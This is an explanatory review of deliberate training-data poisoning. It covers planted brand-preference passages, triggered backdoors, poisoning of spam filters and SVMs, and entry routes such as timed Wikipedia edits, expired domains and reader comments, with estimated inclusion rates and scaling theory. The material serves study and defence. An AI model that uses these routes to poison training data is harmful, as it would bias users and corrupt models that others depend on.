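# Deliberate dataset pollution: how contaminated training data degrades a model's abilities or biases its views

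## What is dataset pollution, and what can it change?

Dataset pollution, which most researchers call data poisoning, means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Someone can do this without access to the model, as long as they can get text or examples into its training data.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short question-and-answer passages that favoured Citroën over Renault on points such as comfort or the range of its electric cars. They mixed 40 of the passages, repeated many times, into the web text they used to train a series of small language models, and kept the other 20 for testing. They did the same for Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. Each test compared two answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and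 recorded which one the model rated as more probable. After training on clean data, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), rated the answer favouring the planted company as more probable in 52.5% of comparisons, averaged over the three pairs. That share rose to 63.7% when planted text made up one token (a word or a piece of one) in every 100,000, and to 71.5% at one token in 1,000.

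### From training data to behaviour

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining is the first and largest. The training program feeds the model passages from a huge corpus, mostly web pages, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the token that really did come next gets more probability. Over a whole corpus this amounts to looking for the parameters θ that minimise

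$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position t and N is the number of tokens. Nothing in the sum records who wrote a token or why. A planted sentence about Citroën acts on the parameters through the same arithmetic as a road test in a motoring magazine. The adjustment also carries over to wordings that the training data never contained, which is why the 20 held-back passages could reveal an effect at all.

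A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one, using examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards. Some developers also give a finished model continued pretraining, which repeats the same prediction task on new text, such as medical or legal documents.

Polluted data can enter at any of these stages. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that an attacker with access to post-training data can do more damage, but that companies often check those data by hand, while pretraining corpora are too large for anyone to verify. Clean training at a later stage can weaken the effect of earlier pollution. When Graf and colleagues put their most heavily polluted 1.3-billion-parameter model through clean post-training, its score dropped from 71.5% to 54.0%. The clean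 model scored 51.3% after the same post-training.

### Two aims: degradation and bias

Someone who pollutes a dataset may want the model to work badly. Capability degradation is a loss of accuracy or usefulness that polluted data cause, either overall or on a chosen task. The attacker may instead want the model to work well but lean a certain way, because the target is the people who use it. Bias injection is a systematic shift that polluted data cause in a model's opinions, preferences or factual beliefs. Graf and colleagues make a similar distinction between attackers who use a model to reach its users and attackers who want to spoil the model itself.

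Degradation and bias can overlap. Zhang and colleagues trained models to claim that California is larger than Texas, which is both a planted belief and a factual error. Testers can measure degradation by scoring a model's answers against correct ones. Many biases have no correct answer to score against, such as how often a model should recommend Citroën, so testers have to compare the model's answers with what the same model would have said without the planted text.

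### From spam filters to language models

Both aims are older than language models. Statistical spam filters learn from mail that users have sorted into spam and legitimate messages, so anyone who can send mail can contribute training data. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed the attacks that researchers had published from 2004 on. Most of them only disguised spam to get it past a trained filter, which is evasion and does not change the filter. In a 2004 technical report from Dalhousie University, Stern, Mason and Shepherd targeted the filter itself by adding common English words to the spam on which they trained and tested it. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming also tried his own method, which took 341,700 extra junk messages to get 101 out of 3,417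 spam messages delivered. He judged poisoning to be "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

That verdict did not last. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made the popular filter SpamBayes useless with 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000. The filter gives each word a raw score:

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{\text{share of spam containing } w}{\text{share of spam containing } w+\text{share of legitimate mail containing } w}$$

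In an inbox with 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, a word that occurs in 20 legitimate messages and one spam message has a spam score of about 0.05, a sign of legitimate mail. Adding 100 attack messages that all contain the word, correctly labelled as spam, raises its score to about 0.83. Attack messages that each contain a whole dictionary raise the scores of tens of thousands of words at once, and the filter starts to block ordinary mail.

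Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used calculus to design a harmful training example. A support vector machine is a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of examples, here images of handwritten digits such as 7s and 1s. They took one image, gave it the wrong label, and computed step by step how to alter its pixels so that the boundary would shift to cause the most errors. In the runs they show, that single image, in a training set of 100, raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than the wrong label did alone. Results varied a good deal from run to run, which they attributed to the small datasets.

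Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write the general problem as one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(V,\theta^{*})\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}(D\cup D_p,\theta)$$

The developer trains as usual on clean data D plus polluted data $D_p$, which produces parameters θ*. The attacker chooses $D_p$ so that a model with those parameters performs as badly as possible on a set of test examples V. Solving this problem exactly takes a lot of computation even for image classifiers, because each candidate $D_p$ requires another round of training. It is infeasible for language model pretraining, and Graf and colleagues wrote their passages by hand instead.

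Attacks that depend on a hidden signal first appeared in 2017, in image recognition, when Gu and colleagues trained a classifier to misread stop signs that carried a sticker. Later attacks targeted small language models, and then the post-training stage of large ones. Zhang and colleagues were the first to pretrain a language model from scratch on polluted data and check which effects remained after it was trained to be a chatbot.

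### How attacks differ

Pollution can be general, which Cinà and colleagues call indiscriminate, or it can have a target. Nelson and colleagues tested both kinds on the same filter. The dictionary attack made the filter misjudge legitimate mail of every kind. A second attack used words the attacker expected in one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. It kept that message out of the inbox up to 90% of the time, while other mail came through. Likewise, a polluted language model may become less fluent in everything it writes, or may answer badly only about one product.

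Effects also differ in whether they need a trigger, a phrase or feature that must appear in the prompt before the planted behaviour shows. Zhang and colleagues planted a trigger that made models answer with gibberish, in some cases for every prompt that contained it. Without the trigger, the polluted models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a more recent attack, carried by 0.1% of the pretraining data, that ordinary testing would not reveal. A polluted model with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. On prompts without the trigger, polluted models gave the planted output at most 0.06% of the time.

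Untriggered effects need no signal, so they reach every user who raises the subject. They are easier to come across than triggered effects but harder to recognise, because a single answer in favour of Citroën looks the same whether or not polluted data caused it.

The amount of pollution can be measured in two ways. The poison rate, written ε, is the polluted share of the training data, and the poison count is the number of polluted documents. A count of 250 is a rate of 0.025% in a collection of a million documents and 0.000025% in a collection of a billion, so the claims that an attack "needs 250 documents" and that it "needs 0.025%" describe increasingly different amounts as datasets grow.

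The unit used to measure the poison rate also matters. In one of the spam experiments, the attack messages made up 2% of all messages, but they were so long that together they held 6.4 times as many tokens as the original mail. The poison rate was therefore about 86% when counted in tokens. Nelson and colleagues point this out, and it makes the headline figure somewhat less impressive.

Experiments also differ in what the attacker knows and can control. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the system, while in a black-box attack the attacker has to work from partial knowledge or a stand-in model.

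| Work | What the attacker knows | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | The learning algorithm and the full training data | The pixels of a few added images with a fixed label |
| Nelson and colleagues | Anything from the language of the mail to the text of one message | The body of some spam messages, but not their headers or labels |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing about the model's design or its post-training | The content of up to 0.1% of pretraining tokens, but not their position |
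| Graf and colleagues | Publicly released filtering tools, but not which pages a crawler will collect | Text on other people's web pages, some of which reaches the corpus |

White-box results show the worst case. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that full knowledge of the training data is generally unrealistic, but add that an attacker could use a similar dataset instead. The attacks in the lower rows are closer to what an outsider could do to a commercial language model.

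### Noise, perplexity and the clean control

Training data contain plenty of errors, gaps and slants that nobody put there to change the model, such as a forum post that misremembers the length of the Nile. This is ordinary data noise. A single wrong fact looks the same whether its author was careless or malicious. But in the digit experiment, a crafted image did far more harm than a plain labelling mistake, which suggests that deliberate and accidental errors may have different effects in bulk.

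Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average in the pretraining formula above. If a model gives each token of a sentence a probability of 1%, the perplexity of that sentence is 100. Researchers may measure a suspect model's perplexity on good text, where a high value suggests that the model is poor. They may also use a trusted model to measure the perplexity of the suspect model's output, where a high value suggests that the output is poor. Zhang and colleagues used the second method with Meta's Llama 3 and classed any answer with a perplexity above 100 as gibberish.

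To show that pollution caused a change in perplexity or any other score, a tester needs a matched clean control, which is a model trained in the same way on the same data, except that harmless items replace the polluted ones. In the Citroën case, the control would be a second model whose corpus had passages about gardening in place of the planted ones. Graf and colleagues come close to this with clean models of each size. Their smallest polluted model, with 65 million parameters, chose the planted favourite 73.9% of the time, about 24 points above an even split. But the clean model of that size chose the same favourite 55.3% of the time, perhaps because of slants in ordinary web text or quirks in the test questions, so the planted text accounts for 18.6 points.

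### The 2025 review and the untriggered case

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, tried to organize the terminology. They reviewed 65 papers and recorded 34 traits of each. Their scheme defines an attack by four choices: the data points the attacker selects (the poison set), the change that serves as a trigger, the behaviour the attacker wants, and the deployment, which covers whether the attacker pollutes only the data or also tampers with the training procedure. It then evaluates the attack on six metrics: success rate, performance on clean inputs, efficiency (how much effect a given poison rate has), persistence through later training and defences, whether the labels on the polluted examples look right to a human, and stealth. The review also finds that hardly anyone has studied pollution by deletion, which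 means removing data instead of adding it.

The scheme grew out of research on image classifiers and is built around the trigger. An attack turns an example (x, y) into (T(x), L(y)), where T adds the trigger to the input and L changes the label. The success rate is the attack's average success on test inputs altered by T. Clean performance is the model's average performance on unaltered inputs, which a good attack is supposed to leave unchanged. Fendley and colleagues include effects without a trigger by letting T be the identity function, T(x) = x.

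This scheme roughly fits the case of the two car makers, with every question that compares them as the poison set. It doesn't fit a general loss of ability, because every prompt then belongs to the poison set and no clean prompts remain for measuring clean performance. The scheme also treats a fall in everyday accuracy as a flaw that might reveal the attack, when here that fall is the attacker's goal. Pretraining text fits poorly too, because it has no labels apart from the text itself, and someone who plants a new web page hasn't relabelled anything.

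The success rate has another weakness, since the review defines it using only the polluted model. This hardly matters when the attack uses a trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, for example, the clean models never produced the planted output on any prompt. Without a trigger, chance and ordinary bias can account for most of the score. The polluted 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured Citroën and the other planted names 71.5% of the time, but its clean counterpart also did so 52.5% of the time.

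## How does polluted data get into a training set?

The public can add to or change many of the sources that developers train on. Site owners write web pages, volunteers edit Wikipedia, and readers leave comments under articles. When a domain name lapses, a stranger can buy it and replace the site's content. Developers also get text privately by buying datasets, paying contractors to write example answers, keeping some of their users' conversations, and having existing models write new text.

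Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists most of these sources. They include Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, and pages collected by Anthropic's own crawler (software that visits sites and copies them). The company also trained on private datasets from unnamed third parties, chats from users who had agreed to it, and text from other models, including some that are not on the market.

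### From the web to the training set

A public web page may never reach a model. A crawler has to visit it before data collection ends, and many site owners tell crawlers to stay away. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a web collection that ends in December 2024 and a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Nothing written after those dates could reach the models through those sources.

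Next, software extracts the plain text from each page, and filters discard most of the resulting documents. The Olmo developers started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Filtering out spam, adult sites, pages in other languages, and very short or repetitive text left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies cut that to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages cut it to 9.7 billion. The final pretraining mix drew on 3.15 billion of these, or about one in 80 of the original documents. A page that exists in only one copy has a better chance of being included than that, because so many of the discarded documents were duplicates.

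The developers sorted the surviving pages by topic and had a classifier score their quality. In one example from the report, the worst 40% of pages on a topic are removed, and the best 5% appear seven times each. So planted text on a well-written page could end up in the training data several times.

### Expired domains and edited encyclopedias

Most early research on pollution assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an attacker could do this.

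Polluted data can enter a training set through expired domains, a problem that mainly affects image datasets. Publishers of these datasets often distribute only a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. If a domain on the list has expired, whoever buys it can choose what those users receive. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images. They bought a few domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted requests. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have polluted. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the model they trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

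They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already tried this and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a domain name dealer who used it to show advertisements.

Publishers can block this attack by listing a digital fingerprint for each image, so that a download tool can reject any image that has changed. The publishers of six datasets added fingerprints after the researchers contacted them. However, the check can reject a large share of the images that are still online. In one older dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The attack is less relevant to text, because archives such as Common Crawl distribute the text itself rather than a list of addresses.

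The second way is to edit Wikipedia articles shortly before a snapshot of the site is taken. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on these periodic snapshots, which keep whatever an article contained at that moment. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who tried every English article once could get a malicious edit into the snapshot for 6.5% of them. For 35 other languages, the estimates ran up to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker below these figures. They suggested that Wikipedia hold each snapshot back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

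### How much of a corpus is Wikipedia?

The damage from such edits depends on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018. For newer corpora, the published figures seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues put Wikipedia's share of the pretraining data for the first OLMo models at 4.3%, and concluded that an attacker could pollute 0.27% of the dataset by editing Wikipedia alone. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3, at 0.067%.

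The first figure refers to tokens and the second to documents. That difference mattered a great deal for the long spam messages, but the published tables show that it doesn't explain the gap here. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the earlier corpus, lists 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks out of 3,059 billion, or 0.14%. The 4.3% therefore looks like 4.3 billion miswritten as a percentage. *OLMo* (2024) similarly lists 3.7 billion tokens from Wikipedia and 2,180 billion from Common Crawl.

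| Corpus | Wikipedia's share of tokens | Wikipedia's share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma (2024) | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Dolma 3 (2025) | 0.04% | 0.067% |

Wikipedia is a small part of both corpora, whichever unit one uses. With the corrected share, editing 6.5% of it would affect about 0.009% of the training data, and only if the attacker replaced the full text of every article they edited. Zhang and colleagues used their higher figure to argue that an attacker could realistically reach a poison rate of 0.1%, the rate in most of their experiments. Wikipedia alone could supply only about one-eleventh of that, though this is still more than the 0.001% at which their gibberish attack worked.

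### The HalfLife estimate

Reader comments offer a much larger surface, because they appear on sites of every kind. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate how often a planted comment would end up in a training corpus. It multiplies the chances of passing each step, where each chance applies only to pages that passed the step before:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{has comments}) \times P(\text{extracted}\mid\text{has comments}) \times P(\text{passes filters}\mid\text{extracted})$$

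The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of December 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones, which averaged 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with the same public tools that helped to produce Dolma 3. The planted text survived extraction, the step that strips out menus and other clutter, in 71.9% of cases. Of the pages that still contained it, 5.5% passed all the filters. The result is

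$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which doesn't follow from these factors and may come from an earlier draft.

A small percentage can be enough for an attack that needs a fixed number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that as few as 250 can plant a triggered behaviour in models of quite different sizes. At a rate of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take about 190,000 crawled pages (250 / 0.0013).

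| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Random crawled pages | | 190,000 |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| The page is in English | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 255 |

The 190,000 pages were drawn at random from the crawl, and most have no comments. The attacker could write on only about 6,500 of them.

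The filters judge whole pages, so whether a short comment gets through depends mostly on the text around it. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, not far above the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but this did not significantly improve the results. A step that removes duplicate documents made no difference either.

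Their comparison of 0.13% of crawled pages with Wikipedia's smaller share of Dolma 3 overstates the attack's reach. The 0.13% would apply to the whole corpus only if the attacker had commented on every page with comments in the crawl. For a collection the size of Olmo 3's, that means billions of pages, even if many are repeat visits to the same address. The 0.13% is also a share of pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents left afterwards. Finally, a page with one planted comment is still mostly ordinary text, since the average web document in Dolma 3 has about 840 tokens and a comment of 37.5 words has perhaps 50.

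The estimate probably overstates how often the first step would succeed. A live site, unlike a saved copy of a page, can require an account, hold a comment for a moderator or delete it as spam. A separate scan found 372,883 pages with comments, but only about 23% accepted comments from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the inclusion rate would fall to about 0.03%, and getting 250 documents included would take more than 800,000 crawled pages. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues posted comments only on test sites they ran themselves.

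### Why advertisements fail

Besides comments, outsiders can put content on other people's pages through automated advertising, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% of the slots were empty, because an advertising network fills a slot only when a visitor's browser runs the code on the page, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it.

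Some crawlers do run the code, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame, a separate page inside the page, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the surrounding text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, none of it from advertisers. About two thirds was Google's suggestions for further topics, and the rest was stray computer code. In HalfLife's terms, the chance of extraction is practically zero, so the number of pages with advertisements doesn't matter. The result doesn't cover sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own text.

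### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. To see what this does to planted material, Graf and colleagues took polluted pages that had passed the filters and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted material | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
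| An instruction repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| The trigger phrase in a harmful exchange | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer in the same exchange | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting pages before training works well against attacks that depend on exact strings, including most triggers, but much less well against bias injection. Random characters have no meaning for a paraphrase to preserve, while a claim that Citroën's seats are comfortable keeps its point in other words. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, the inclusion rate for a fluent claim would fall from 0.13% to about 0.09%. The question-and-answer format around the claims survived less often, in 34.3% of pages.

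The test used one model and one prompt, with another language model judging whether the claims remained after rewriting. A rewriter told to drop unsupported opinions might remove far more of the claims.

### Text from contractors and other models

Rewriting is part of a larger shift towards training on model-written text. After pretraining, the *Olmo 3* developers ran a shorter stage on 100 billion selected tokens to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding. About 57.5 billion of those tokens came from datasets labelled synthetic, and language models wrote much of that text. If one of those models has a slant, its text may pass the slant on, even if no outsider has tampered with the new dataset.

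Public text can also re-enter the training data this way. The selected tokens include 5.9 billion from flashcards based on Reddit posts and 3 billion from questions and answers based on Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplies 0.04% of the pretraining tokens but is the basis for 3% of the tokens in this later stage. It is unclear whether a planted claim would survive conversion into a quiz question, since Graf and colleagues tested only paraphrase.

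The Olmo developers tested many candidate datasets before using them. In the standard test, they briefly trained one model on an even mix of the new data and ordinary web text and another on web text alone, then compared their benchmark scores. Such a test would probably detect a dataset that damaged the model's mathematics, but probably not one that favoured Citroën, because none of the benchmarks measures brand preference.

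Purchased and contracted data give an attacker a more direct route because they bypass crawlers and web filters. Manual checks offer some protection, but they can't always reveal how the data were made. OpenAI has thousands of contractors who help to improve its models, and Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Nothing suggests that they meant to change how a model behaves. The case shows that someone was checking the work, but also that text from a model can end up in work that a developer has paid people to do.

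### Filters at commercial developers

HalfLife's figures come from a single open pipeline, and companies may filter their data more or less strictly. Its English filter alone removed about 60% of the pages that reached it. Anthropic presumably has no such filter, since its training data deliberately include languages as small as Breton, so more pages with comments could get through. But it may have other filters that remove comments entirely. Anthropic collected some of its data for Claude Opus 5 as late as July 2026, the month it released the model, so recent text had a better chance of getting in than it did with Olmo 3.

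Outsiders can't work out the rates from what Anthropic has published. In its summary, the company says it removes illegal content by "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking", but doesn't explain any of these. For another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mentions several cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, in its assessment *Claude Opus 5* (2026), gave the summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and noted that it describes no individual dataset except Common Crawl.

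## How does polluted data lower a model's general ability?

Polluted text that gets past the filters enters the same average as everything else in the corpus. If it makes up a share ε of the tokens, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta)=(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\varepsilon\,L_{\text{polluted}}(\theta)$$

where the two losses are the average prediction errors on clean and on polluted text. With clean text alone, the best parameters would be at the point θ₀ where the clean loss is lowest. Polluted text usually favours other parameters, so the mixture has its lowest point somewhere else, and a model at that point predicts clean text slightly worse.

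### How far the parameters move

At θ₀ the clean loss is level, like the bottom of a bowl, so at first only the polluted text pulls on the parameters. Let g be the slope of the polluted loss at θ₀. It has one number for each parameter and gives the direction and strength of the pull. As the parameters move away, the clean loss begins to pull them back. How hard it pulls depends on its curvature H, a matrix of how fast the slope in each direction changes as the parameters move. After a small move δ the clean slope is about Hδ, and the parameters settle where the two pulls cancel, at Hδ + εg ≈ 0. This gives

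$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$$

For a model with one parameter, a clean loss of (θ − 3)² and a polluted loss of (θ − 5)², H is 2 and g is −4, so the shift is 2ε. With 10% polluted data, the parameter settles at 3.2 and the clean loss rises from 0 to 0.04. With 1%, it settles at 3.02 and the clean loss rises to 0.0004, so reducing the pollution by a factor of 10 reduces the increase in clean loss by a factor of 100.

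Polluted data moves the parameters further in directions where the clean loss curves gently. If the clean loss were 0.1(θ − 3)², then 1% of polluted data would move the parameter to about 3.18, nine times as far as before, and raise the clean loss by about eight times as much. Large models have many of these shallow directions, which the clean data constrains only weakly.

### A power law in pretraining

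Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how the damage grows with the poison rate. They trained models similar in design to OLMo on C4, a corpus of web pages, with short polluted chats inserted between the documents. In each chat, the user's message contained a fixed trigger. The reply was random characters in one set of runs and a French translation of an English document in the other. They then tested the models on clean web text, which measured the side effect on ordinary ability rather than the triggered behaviour.

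They compared each polluted model with a clean one that had the same design, number of training tokens and schedule:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{perplexity of the polluted model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}}-1$$

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the polluted one 21, Δ is 5%.

| Parameters | Layers | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 8 | 8.7 billion |
| 388 million | 12 | 12.8 billion |
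| 490 million | 16 | 13.9 billion |
| 774 million | 16 | 16.5 billion |
| 1,287 million | 12 | 39.9 billion |

The results roughly followed a power law,

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

with an exponent a that was not a whole number. Both C and a drifted during training, and at the end of the planned training budget both were higher for larger models. So larger models lost more at high poison rates, but their losses also shrank faster as the rate fell. Part of this may come from longer training. The paper's formula for the token budget gives 19.9 billion for the largest model, half of what the table lists.

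Some of the measured damage may also have occurred because the polluted model trained on fewer clean tokens, since both models trained on the same total number. Losing a small share of its clean data would lower a model's accuracy somewhat even if the polluted tokens taught it nothing, and the drop should be roughly proportional to ε.

### Why a smooth problem gives an exponent of 2

Halder and colleagues prove a result that makes the fractional exponent surprising. They assume that both losses can be written as power series near θ₀, that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction there, and that the test loss is lowest at θ₀.

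Under these conditions the best parameters follow a single smooth path as ε grows from zero, so the damage is also a power series in ε and contains only whole powers. There is no constant term, because no pollution means no damage. The term in ε disappears too, since the test loss is level at θ₀ and a small step from a level point costs nothing to first order. The first term left is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{2}}{2}\,g^{\top}H^{-1}GH^{-1}g$$

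where G is the curvature of the test loss. The exponent is therefore 2, as in the one-parameter example, unless this term happens to vanish. Any other exponent means that at least one of the assumptions fails.

One of them almost certainly does, because developers stop training before the model reaches the lowest point, and even the lowest point for the training data is not quite the lowest for the test data. The test loss therefore still has a slope, and the term in ε returns. But that term only gives an exponent of 1 at low poison rates, so Halder and colleagues looked for something that could produce a fractional exponent.

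### How heavy tails can give a fraction

They found it in heavy-tailed data, where very large values are rare but still common enough to matter. In their toy regression problem, the chance that a clean example's size exceeds t is t^(−q). With q = 2, one example in 100 is larger than 10, and one in 10,000 is larger than 100. These rare examples hold much of the useful signal.

The learner protects itself by clipping large values at a level τ. A higher level keeps more of the rare signal, but it also lets polluted examples have more influence, because the attacker scales them to stay just under the clip. Each example in the problem affects only one parameter. If there are only a few examples per parameter, the damage is, leaving out constants,

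$$\tau^{-q}+\varepsilon\tau^{2}$$

The first term is the signal lost to clipping. The second comes from the small share of parameters that receive a polluted example and too little clean data to outweigh it. For q = 2, the sum is smallest when τ = ε^(−1/4), and both terms then equal ε^0.5. In general, the exponent of ε is q/(q + 2).

With plenty of data, every parameter receives many clean examples and many polluted ones, so the clean examples dilute the pollution. The damage becomes (τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)², and the exponent is 2 − 2/q, which is 1 when q = 2. Halder and colleagues prove both results for the toy problem, and their simulations agree for values of q from 1.5 to 4.

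The exponent a determines how much a developer gains by cleaning the data. Suppose polluted text raises perplexity by 10%, and the developer removes 99% of that text, so that ε falls a hundredfold. If a = 2, the increase in perplexity shrinks by a factor of 100², or 10,000, to 0.001%. If a = 0.5, it shrinks by a factor of only 10, to 1%.

The exponent is a fraction, 0.5, because the best clipping level τ changes with the poison rate ε. If τ were fixed, the damage would follow whole powers of ε again. The toy problem therefore assumes that the learner knows ε and the attacker knows τ. Its damage also includes the signal that the learner clips away, so the exponent is a poor guide to a language model trained without such a defence.

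### From the toy problem to language models

Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts as a clip in language models. In their simplified account of late training, a model trained for time T has learned a share 1 − e^(−λT) of what it could learn in a direction with curvature λ. That share is 99% when λT is 5 and 1% when λT is 0.01, so stopping at time T leaves the directions with the lowest curvature mostly unlearned.

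As training continues, the unlearned part of the clean signal shrinks like T^(−β), while the influence of the polluted data grows like T^γ. The damage then has two main terms, one proportional to εT^(γ−β) and the other to ε²T^(2γ). They are equal when T is about ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and at that training time the exponent is

$$a=\frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

This argument depends on shallow directions being common, which Halder and colleagues checked on a model with 168 million parameters. Over the lowest curvatures they could resolve reliably, the share of directions with curvature below x grew roughly as x^0.3, which is a heavy tail in the sense the theory requires. Putting 0.3 into their formula, with their neutral values for the quantities they did not measure, gives an exponent of a ≈ 1.13. Removing 99% of the polluted text would then reduce the damage about 180-fold. The exponent is a prediction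 of the theory and was not fitted to the training runs.

The account's weak point is how it treats training time. The formula holds only near the time when the two terms are equal, and that time depends on ε, but a developer normally fixes the length of training in advance. Halder and colleagues assume that their runs were about the right length, and they present the account as a plausible mechanism that further experiments would have to confirm.

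For a fixed T, the damage is the sum of a term in ε and a term in ε². Over a limited range, such a sum can look like a power law with a fractional exponent. For example, ε + 20ε² grows 25-fold between ε = 1% and ε = 10%, as would a power law with an exponent of 1.4. This might explain the exponents of the larger models, which started near 1 and rose during training. It doesn't explain those of the smaller models, which also started near 1 but then fell, because such a sum always has an exponent between 1 and 2 when both terms are positive.

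### What random noise does

Random text is the simplest kind of pollution, and even large amounts do little harm to language models. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on web text mixed with random tokens. Loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when noise made up 5% of the data, and by about 1% when it made up 20%. For a model with a loss of 3, a 1% rise in loss increases perplexity by about 3%.

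Four times as much noise thus did about five times the damage. Two rounded figures aren't enough to determine the exponent a, but this is much closer to a proportional increase than to the sixteenfold increase that a = 2 would give. Some of the damage again came from training on less clean text, since the gap narrowed when Ru and colleagues compared models that had seen the same amount of it.

They explain the small effect by assuming that clean text and noise never share the same opening words. A model can then distinguish the two from context and make vague predictions after gibberish without changing its predictions after normal prose. If so, polluted text that starts like an ordinary article and continues wrongly should do more harm per token than pure noise, because it trains the model to make a different prediction in the same context.

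There is only thin evidence that polluted data does damage that doesn't show up in the loss on clean text. Ru and colleagues also tried noise drawn from a narrow range of the vocabulary, which raised the loss less than ordinary random tokens did. A simple linear classifier trained on the resulting model's internal features averaged 69.8% accuracy on four text classification tasks, compared with 71.2% for the clean model. The difference disappeared with a slightly more flexible classifier.

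Noise can do much more damage than this when it makes training unstable. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models with 472 million to 5.2 billion parameters, repeating each experiment with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous low for at least 600 steps, a rise equivalent to at least 65% higher perplexity. None of the runs on clean data diverged. At a noise rate of 5%, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs.

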